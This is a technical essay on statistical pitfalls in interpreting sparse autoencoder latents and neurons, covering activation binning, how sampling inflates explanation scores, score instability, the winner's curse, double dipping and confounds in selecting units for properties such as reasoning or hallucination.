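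For a sparse latent, restricting the data to active inputs usually raises the correlation rather than lowering it. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, with an average activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 when active. Across the whole corpus, where nearly every value is zero, the standard deviation is only 0.06. Keeping just the active passages multiplies it by about 50. Under the linear model, a correlation of 0.6 among active passages would be about 0.015 in the full corpus. Narrowing the sample further to the top examples would usually lower the correlation. A reported correlation therefore means little unless the researcher says which inputs it covers.

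### How should bins be drawn and weighted?

Dividing activations into bins keeps the weaker ones in view, but the result depends on how the researcher draws the bins and averages over them. Take another hypothetical latent, active on 1,000 passages, with activations from 0 to 10. Bins of equal width might look like this:

| Activation | Passages | Mention coffee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 800 | 160 | 20% |
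| 2 to 4 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 6 to 8 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Bins of equal count would hold 200 passages each, and the top one would contain every passage with an activation above 2. Of those passages, 65% mention coffee, compared with all of the passages in the top bin when bins have equal width. Both kinds of bin are in use. Oikarinen and Weng divide each neuron's range into eight buckets of equal width in their charts, and note that the higher buckets contain far fewer images. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, describes a score that samples from quantiles.

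Averaging over the bins creates a second problem. A simple average of the five shares in the table is 70%, but only 290 of the 1,000 passages mention coffee, so coverage is 29%. The average gives the 10 strongest passages as much weight as the 800 weakest. To recover coverage, each bin has to count in proportion to its size:

coverage = Σ (passages in bin / all active passages) × share in bin

Another option is to weight each passage by its activation. If the average activation in each bin equals the bin's midpoint, 47% of this latent's total activation falls on passages that mention coffee. This summary is reasonable for someone who thinks strong activations matter more. It also helps explain the dispute over the bridge latent, because the text can be unrelated to the bridge most of the time the latent is active, even if a large share of the total activation falls on text about the bridge.

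La Rosa and colleagues chose clusters over quantiles because a quantile boundary can split a single concept's activations between two bins, and the search for labels may then miss the concept. The drawback is that cluster boundaries differ from unit to unit, so the strongest cluster may hold 1% of one unit's activations and 10% of another's.

The top bins of an equal-width scale are also noisy. In the example, all 10 of the strongest passages mention coffee, but that would happen about 6% of the time even if the true rate at that strength were 75%.

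Plotting only the average of each bin can make a relationship look much tighter than it is. In the linear model above, the average outcome in each large bin falls almost exactly on the line, so the correlation between the bins' average activations and average outcomes is close to 1, even though the correlation across individual inputs is still 0.6. Showing the spread and the number of inputs in each bin prevents this mistake.

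## How does sampling change the score of an explanation?

Coverage is easy to compute once someone has judged whether each active passage mentions coffee. With hundreds of thousands of units, researchers have language models do the judging and reduce the results to one score per explanation. The choice of test inputs can give a poor explanation a nearly perfect score.

### Scoring by simulation

In simulation scoring, the method that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2, a language model called the simulator predicts a unit's activation *s* on each token from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations *a*:

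score = Cov(*s*, *a*) / (SD(*s*) × SD(*a*))

A score of 1 means the predicted and real activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the explanation doesn't help predict the activations. The predictions don't need to match the unit's scale, because doubling all of them leaves the correlation unchanged.

The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe two problems with testing explanations on a random sample of text. Neurons activate so rarely that the sample may not represent what they do. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no simple explanation that fits them across all text. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of top examples and randomly drawn inputs, called top-and-random sampling. Even on this easier test, explanations of layer 10 neurons scored only 0.147 on average.

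If a latent is so rare that a random sample contains no active passage, its score is undefined, because the real activations are all zero and so SD(*a*) is zero. For the coffee latent, a random sample would need 10,000 passages to contain one active passage on average. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulation on 100 short contexts costs about $3,600 per 100,000 latents with an open model. At that rate, 10,000 contexts would cost about $360,000. The paper describes oversampling the top examples as a cheap way to reduce variance, but one that introduces bias.

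Selecting text by activation strength tends to raise scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) used top-and-random scores, which are computed on a mix of top-activating and random text, to compare SAE latents with alternatives such as random directions. Scores on random text alone were much lower, though the latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

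### How can an explanation that is far too broad score well?

Suppose a unit fires on 200 of 100,000 inputs, and all 200 have some property. In total, 1,000 of the inputs have that property. The unit fires on only 20% of them, so the property is five times too broad as an explanation of when the unit fires.

Now suppose we score the explanation on 25 of the unit's top inputs and 25 random ones. All 25 top inputs have the property, and the random inputs add 0.25 more on average, of which 0.05 are also top inputs. About 99% of the inputs with the property in this sample (25.05 of 25.25) are top inputs, compared with 20% in the full data. In 82% of such samples, the explanation makes no mistakes, because the random half contains no input that has the property but leaves the unit silent.

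The table extends the example to broader properties and treats the unit as either on or off. The last column gives the correlation for a large sample in which half are top-activating examples and half are random.

| Share of inputs with the property | Firing rate on the property | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.99 |
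| 10% | 2% | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.58 |

A property that holds on one input in ten is 50 times too broad for this unit, but it would still score above 0.8, the threshold OpenAI used for well-explained neurons.

Real simulation scores are harder to inflate because the simulator has to predict every token, and most tokens in a top excerpt have no activation. An explanation like "any word" would fail. But the tokens without activation come from the same few passages, which may not include the cases that would reveal a subtler mistake. A 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given only the explanation "the word stop" would mark every "stop" and could still score highly, because other uses of the word are rare in the test text.

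### Do high-scoring explanations hold up?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence, and the researchers tested whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation.

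The average firing rate on the property was 0.64 and the average coverage was 0.50. They combined the two in an F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × coverage × firing rate / (coverage + firing rate)

The mean F1 was 0.56, much better than the zero from pairing neurons with random explanations, but far below what a score of 0.8 suggests. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in one test sentence, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

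Top-and-random sampling can hide both kinds of error. The low firing rate means many explanations were too broad, an error that random text rarely reveals. The low coverage means the neurons also fired on text the explanations left out, and much of that text probably activated them too weakly to appear among the top examples. Huang, Geiger and colleagues counted every activation above zero, so a weak response to something unrelated lowered coverage as much as a strong one.

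They also work through a case. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The original scores used five top excerpts and five random ones. If a share *n* of excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

If "2001" appeared in one excerpt per 1,000, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time. In their own test, about half the sentences written to fit the explanation would contain "2001", so the mistake would be obvious.

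Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so the score did not help rank the best explanations. It could still be useful across all neurons, since these 300 all scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a restricted range would weaken almost any correlation.

### Testing the scoring methods themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out that judging only top examples measures only coverage. They also devised two tests of scoring methods. In both, they start with correct labels showing which inputs have the property that best describes a unit, then damage the labels and check whether the score falls, as it should.

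- **Missing labels test:** remove the label from a random half of the inputs that have it. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- **Extra labels test:** add the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

For an ideal unit, removing labels halves coverage and leaves the firing rate on the property at 1, while adding labels halves that firing rate and leaves coverage at 1. Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to simulated ideal units and to real units from vision and language models. A method passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units every time. The table shows how often the score fell for real units.

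| Scoring method | Labels missing | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Firing rate alone | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.83% | 60.26% |

Only five of the 18 methods passed both tests. They were correlation with uniform sampling, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union (inputs with both the property and an activation, divided by inputs with either) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy fails because nearly all inputs lack the property and don't activate the unit, so an explanation can be correct on almost every input and still be useless. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to every activation makes it nearly useless.

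The simulated units show how top-and-random sampling makes correlation, an otherwise good measure, unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, as in the example above. For a unit active on a share *p* of inputs, doubling the labels adds an extra label to about a share *p* of the whole dataset, so the random half has a roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵ chance of including at least one extra label.

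| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Chance of an extra label in the random half | Score fell, top-and-random | Score fell, uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 100% |

The match is close because only the random inputs can reveal that an explanation is too broad, and 25 of them are too few for a rarely active unit. The bias is therefore larger for units that are active less often. The test will almost always miss an overbroad explanation of a latent active on one input in 10,000, but it will usually catch an equally overbroad explanation of a neuron active on one input in ten. Comparisons of latents and neurons that use top and random inputs may favor latents simply because they are active less often. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the reported gap this explains.

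Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the property with the next broader category in a dictionary of word meanings, because randomly added labels are an artificial kind of error. With uniform sampling, the correlation fell for 99.6% of the units tested. With top-and-random sampling, it fell for 70%, which is still a failure, though better than the 47% for randomly added labels on the same units.

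Oikarinen and colleagues then compared the methods on units whose function they already knew, such as the outputs of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each method ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling but 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, about the same as coverage alone (0.67). Output units may differ from hidden ones, but the result fits the others. They note that researchers could still oversample top examples if they corrected the score for the unequal sampling.

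### Which examples should the explaining model see?

Sampling also affects the explanation itself. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 active examples of each latent, taken from the top activations, at random from all activations, or equally from each tenth of the activation range. They compared the resulting explanations on more than 500 latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

For each latent, the test used 100 active contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 silent ones. Paulo and colleagues scored the explanations in three ways that take less compute than simulation. In *detection*, a language model uses the explanation to predict which contexts activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each context are marked, and the model uses the explanation to predict whether the latent activates on those tokens. In *embedding* scoring, a small model turns the explanation and the contexts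 into vectors, and the score measures how reliably the active contexts lie closer to the explanation than the silent ones. Chance is 0.5 for all three scores, and the table gives medians.

| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
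| None (explanation of another latent) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are small, and embedding scores reverse the order. The explanations also fail in different ways, which is the more useful finding. Those written from top examples were better at rejecting contexts with no activation. Explanations written from a wider sample lost less accuracy as activations weakened, but were sometimes too broad.

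Sampling beyond the top examples helps when the weaker activations fit the theme of the strongest ones, but it can obscure that theme when they don't. For one latent, the model's explanation from top examples was "the concept of a buffer". With a wider sample, the explanation also included words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the explanation from top examples was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89. The wider sample led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored only 0.54.

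Which sampling method scores higher depends partly on the test. Paulo and colleagues note that explanations written from top examples would not look weaker if the test also used only top examples. EleutherAI had found the same advantage for wide sampling in GPT-2, and remarks that scores should rise when explanations are written and tested on the same kind of examples. A researcher who cares mainly about strong activations could reasonably prefer explanations written from top examples.

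Testing on equal numbers of active and silent contexts also makes an explanation look more specific than it is. An explanation that fits 80% of active contexts and 5% of silent ones has an accuracy of 87.5% on a balanced test. But if the latent is active in one context per 1,000, it fires on only 1.6% of the contexts that fit the explanation. A hundred random silent contexts are much better than five, but they still reveal little about a mistake that affects one context in 1,000.

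Many tests use only a few contexts per explanation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores each neuron's explanation on ten active contexts, sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten inactive ones. The average score is 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a conventional model that predicts text equally well. A difference this large over 100 neurons is good evidence that short explanations separate active from inactive contexts better in the sparse model. But a high score isn't good evidence that an explanation is specific, since explanations that fitted every active context and a tenth of all inactive ones would average 0.95.

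### Do scores stay the same when the test is repeated?

Even without bias, a score can depend on which examples happen to be in the sample. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the corpus, the random draw of active examples, the model that wrote the explanation, or the wording of the explanation. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

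The main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and about 0 if latents have no lasting differences in score. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Each cell below gives Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
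| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation barely changed its simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples from the same corpus almost completely changed how the latents ranked. The ten latents that scored best on either measure in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict. Score changes between corpora are harder to interpret, because a latent may really behave differently on computer code than on encyclopedia articles. But this can't easily explain why scores were also unstable between two collections of web text.

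Averages over many latents were steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Researchers often use such averages to compare SAE designs, but the choice of design had little effect on scores. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. The design accounted for at most 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. A small difference in average score between two papers' SAEs could therefore come entirely from their test data.

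Small samples probably explain some of the instability. The corpora were so small that requiring ten active examples per latent would have excluded half of the latents on Apertus. With more examples, the scores should depend less on which ones are drawn. The study also covered only one layer of each model and used only one scoring model. Van der Ben and colleagues treat their variance shares as approximate.

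They found fuzzing unreliable under every change, but Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection. Both results could be true if fuzzing works well with 200 contexts per latent and badly with only a few, but no study has tested this directly.

### What does a high score mean in a model that has learned nothing?

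A score can also be high, accurate and stable without showing that the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs for randomized and trained language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the latents got about the same fuzzing scores. The trained models had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes, while the results overlapped at the largest.

In one control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. Fuzzing can therefore distinguish structure from noise, but it can't show whether the structure came from training. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can pick up this similarity. If one of its latents fires only on "the", then "fires on the word *the*" is a correct explanation and should score highly.

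In trained models but not randomized ones, the latents' activations were spread over more different tokens with each layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. Heap and colleagues call this spread a preliminary measure, and they don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the language model gives the opposite result. Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE with random directions on a trained model, and its explanations scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to chance. This seems to conflict with the BERT study, in which annotators saw patterns in the top examples of most random directions. This may be because Paulo and colleagues tested explanations across the whole range of activations, where a theme shared by ten extreme sentences would help little. But the two studies also used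 different models and judges, so this is only a plausible reason.

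## What goes wrong when units are chosen by their activations?

Interpretability researchers often start with a property and look for units that respond to it. To find where a model represents sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a researcher might run it on sycophantic and honest answers to the same questions, rank thousands of latents by how much their activations differ between the two sets, and study those at the top. This selects units instead of inputs. The top latents rank high partly by chance, and they may also respond to something else that differs between the sets, such as answer length.

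The ranking rule affects which latents win. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two rules in current use. One keeps the latents with the largest positive and negative differences in mean activation between datasets A and B. This favors latents whose activations are large in general, and their averages also tend to be the noisiest. The other rule divides by the variances:

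score = |mean_A − mean_B| / (variance_A + variance_B)

Dividing by the variances overcorrects for scale. If one latent's activations are exactly a tenth of another's, its difference in means is a tenth as large but its variances are a hundredth as large. Its score is therefore ten times as high, although both latents separate the datasets equally well. Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, is the same for both.

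Each of these rules selects from far more candidates than anyone could check by hand. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) searches SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents using 1,400 pairs of answers and sets aside another 350 prompts for evaluation.

### The winner's curse

Suppose 1,000 latents have no true difference in activation between two datasets. Each measured difference is then pure noise. Assume that the noise is normal and independent across latents, and measure it in standard errors. The chance that all 1,000 scores fall below *t* is Φ(*t*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which reaches one half at *t* = 3.20. The average of the best score is

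E[best] = ∫ *t* × 1000 φ(*t*) Φ(*t*)⁹⁹⁹ d*t* ≈ 3.24

where φ is the normal density. Anyone who tested only that latent would get a *p*-value of about 0.001. On fresh data its average score is zero, because nothing about the latent had caused the first score. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Latents with no true difference | Expected best score, in standard errors |
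|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Latents that fire together have correlated noise, which makes the best score somewhat less extreme.

When some latents do differ, the top score usually reflects both a true difference and noise. If true differences are normally distributed with variance *τ*² and the noise has variance *σ*², the expected true difference is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) times the measured one. This is regression to the mean, applied to units. If the two variances are equal, the best of 1,000 latents scores 4.6 standard errors on average, and half of that is noise. Four times as much data would cut *σ*² to a quarter, and noise would then account for a fifth of the top score.

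### Double dipping

Double dipping means using the same data both to choose a question and to answer it. A researcher does this by ranking latents on a dataset and then using the same dataset to compute a *p*-value for the top-ranked one. The statistician Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992, and *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces warnings about it back to the 1940s.

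Neufeld, Perry and Witten simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for targets chosen using the same data. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value.

| What the data chose | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of several candidates | 1% | 78% | 89% |
| A region found by a regression tree | 36% | 89% | 91% |
| Two clusters to compare | 37% | 86% | 91% |

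Double dipping distorts results most when the evidence is weakest. With a strong signal, the same candidate is selected nearly every time, so the choice hardly depends on noise and needs no correction.

A Bonferroni correction, which widens the intervals to allow for the number of candidates, only partly solves this. In another simulation, one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had 0. The corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. The uncorrected intervals never contained it in those cases.

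Brain imaging has the same problem. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks that each give one signal, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to some condition for further analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found double dipping, the use of the same data for both selection and analysis, in 57 studies and could not rule it out in another 20.

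They also showed how large the distortion can be by selecting voxels using all of their data before dividing it into training and test halves. A classifier could apparently tell from those voxels what kind of object a person was viewing and which of two tasks the person was doing, with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well on random numbers. Splitting the data had not helped because the selection had already used both halves. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the object. The object finding was therefore real but exaggerated, while the task finding was entirely an artifact.

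Some of the 57 studies' main claims may not have depended on the circular analysis, and many of the distortions may have been small. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all of the studies were wrong.

Sorting units into activation bins can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a hypothetical study in which a population of neurons shows no overall change after some manipulation. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the quiet ones became more active. Regression to the mean would produce that rise even if the manipulation did nothing.

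### The dead salmon

A better-known warning from brain imaging is about running many tests. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes scanning a dead fish while showing it photographs of people and asking it what emotions they were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a statistically significant response to the photographs at a threshold of *p* < 0.001. About eight should pass by chance, and false positives tend to cluster because neighboring voxels share noise. After correction for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant.

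*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has this problem and a deeper one. It uses "dead salmon" to mean an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It collects examples from many methods applied to networks with random weights. Maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can still look plausible after its weights are randomized. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, recover information from random networks. Searches for the circuit behind a behavior also find circuits in random networks. The paper also cites the interpretable latents that Heap and colleagues found in randomized language models.

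Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. In the harder ones, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore proposes running the entire analysis on *B* randomized copies of the network and computing

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

It tried this on probes, with 100 randomized copies for each of three tasks. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random copies. In identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter the model Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained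 about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones, but by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

Like the latents from randomized models, the probes on random networks were picking up information already in the input. The first result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, though, because the later layers had a growing advantage that the test may have been too weak to confirm.

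The test is useful for latents ranked by activation because the researcher can repeat the whole search in every random network. Each search produces a top latent that ranked first by chance, and the researcher compares the real network's top latent with these instead of with a typical latent.

The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. "The network uses the first unit" and "the network uses the second unit" both predict every output correctly, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more ordinary data. But if we keep the input at 0 and set either unit to 1 by hand, the output changes, which shows that both units matter.

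The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that researchers estimate from data. They would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error:

expected error = average over questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If several explanations have equally low error, researchers should report all of them, along with the uncertainty. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Ranking latents by activation is reasonable under that exemption, provided that nobody presents the ranking itself as a test.

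### How many of the chosen latents are there by luck?

A researcher may want to keep a list of latents instead of only the top-scoring one. If someone tests 32,000 latents unrelated to sentiment at *p* < 0.05, about 1,600 will pass. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false positive unlikely. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses such a correction when matching neurons to concepts. But with 32,000 tests, a latent would need a score of about 4.8 standard errors to pass, so many real but weaker associations would fail.

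A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with "knockoffs", which are synthetic copies of the latents. The copies imitate the correlations among the real latents, but the procedure generates them without looking at the sentiment labels. A logistic regression then predicts sentiment from the originals and copies together, and each latent gets the statistic

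*W* = |weight on the original| − |weight on its copy|

A latent with nothing to add about sentiment is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents at or below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless ones are at or above *t*. The method selects every latent with *W* ≥ *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

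Enkhbayar applied this to 512 latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

The 10% is an average over repeated uses of the method, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. It also depends on the copies being statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The true rate could therefore differ from 10%, and a run with one random seed can't show by how much.

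Enkhbayar goes too far in interpreting the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation. The method tests whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so two latents that carry the same signal could both fail. The 512 latents were also chosen from 32,768 for having the highest average activation. This selection did not use the labels, so it should not create false positives, but the result provides little evidence about rarer latents.

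The paper also cites as support a large difference in *W* between selected and rejected latents, with Cohen's *d* of 1.79. This comparison is double dipping, because *W* determined which latents were selected. Comparing the top quarter of purely random normal numbers with the rest would give a *d* of about 2.7 by the same formula. The evidence for the 129 latents is how few latents had strongly negative values of *W*.

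### Why doesn't fresh data remove a confound?

A measured difference between two datasets has three parts:

measured difference = effect of the property + effect of everything else that differs + noise

More data reduces only the noise. Testing on fresh data from the same source reveals which units were selected by chance, but any other difference between the datasets will appear again.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that distinguish good reasoning from bad. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read these solutions.

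Across all the latents, the two groups overlapped almost completely. Their silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones, was 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the latents that individually separated the groups and compressed their activations into a simple map, which raised the score to 0.79. They attribute the increase to the selection step. An SAE trained on ordinary text had no latents that met the cutoff, and its 50 best gave a score of only 0.02.

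They checked what else differed between the groups. The typical good solution had 1,211 words and the typical bad one 453. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. They used the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one, to measure how well such cues predict the reward.

| What the classifier could use | AUC (0.5 = chance) |
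|---|---|
| Length only | 0.60 |
| Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section | 0.70 |
| All words and phrases | 0.84 |
| All words and phrases except digits and answer cues | 0.83 |

The boxed answer alone would give 0.65. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly detect whether a solution is complete, rather than whether its reasoning is good. That is plausible, but the table doesn't fully establish it. The 0.70 varied widely between test folds (±0.20), and removing the answer cues hardly affected the text classifier, so the groups must also differ in other wording, some of which could reflect better reasoning. The results do show that the text alone separates the groups fairly well, so a latent that separates them need not represent reasoning.

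### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. Several earlier studies had compared step-by-step reasoning with other text and labeled the latents with the largest differences as reasoning features. But written reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that detects "wait" would also show a large difference.

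Sparse autoencoders may even favor such latents. Ma and colleagues model an activation vector as a cue of size *a* in one direction plus reasoning content of total size *b* spread over *k* − 1 other directions. The penalty that keeps latents sparse, *λ*, removes any component smaller than *λ*/2. They prove that the expected share of the content's squared size that survives is at most

√(2/π) × exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = *λ*√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

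If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *λ* is 0.2, the cue keeps 90% of its size, while content keeps at most 48% of its squared size when spread over 100 directions and at most 0.3% when spread over 900. The model is deliberately simple, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

Those experiments covered 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, and used the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's *d* in each. In the main models, these latents had an average *d* of 0.68 to 1.04. These values are too high to be due to chance, since with 1,000 texts in each group, the top 100 of 16,384 latents with no true difference would average only about 0.13. The differences would almost certainly appear again in fresh samples of the same texts.

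The team then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words, such as three single words or a three-word phrase, into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the latents became noticeably more active. In the 14 configurations with the main models, 23% to 66% showed a large effect (*d* of at least 0.8). The team classified each latent by its strongest result across several ways of inserting words, so the winner's curse may have inflated the number of small effects but is unlikely to have produced many large ones.

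The team used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the latents that did not respond to inserted words. For each latent, the model generated a guess at what it detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its maximum, and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. The model produced both kinds for every latent and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down".

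The injection results are strong evidence that a high rank in such a comparison does not identify a reasoning feature. The second stage is harder to interpret because the search allowed up to ten rounds of attempts per latent. A good latent for coffee might also fail if a capable model kept looking for exceptions. Running the same search on latents with well-established explanations would show how hard it is to pass. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, so that no single latent would pass.

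### When the winners are interchangeable

Even when the chosen units predict the property, other units might predict it just as well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons signal when a language model is making things up. They trained a sparse classifier on all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, using questions that the model had answered correctly in either all ten attempts or none. The classifier kept between 4 and 10 neurons per dataset. Those neurons predicted false answers very well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.97), but much less well on general web questions (AUC 0.63).

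The chosen neurons did predict hallucination, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 chosen, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. A sparse classifier tends to keep one member of such a group and drop the rest. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the general trivia data and repeated the selection, two runs typically agreed on roughly six neurons out of ten. A classifier that spreads its weight over correlated neurons ranked only one of the original ten among its top ten. The chosen neurons should not be called *the* hallucination neurons, although they may be adequate for detecting hallucination.

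Which latents are chosen can also depend on the training run that produced the SAE. In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous values make one direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE can rebuild this direction from several latents whose other components cancel out, and that each training run produces a different combination. Ablating one of these latents breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, so these latents rank as highly important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for a random 50.

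Removing the dominant direction before training, then adding it back to the SAE's output, largely solved the problem. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Two Gemma 2 models did not need the fix because the direction was less dominant in them.

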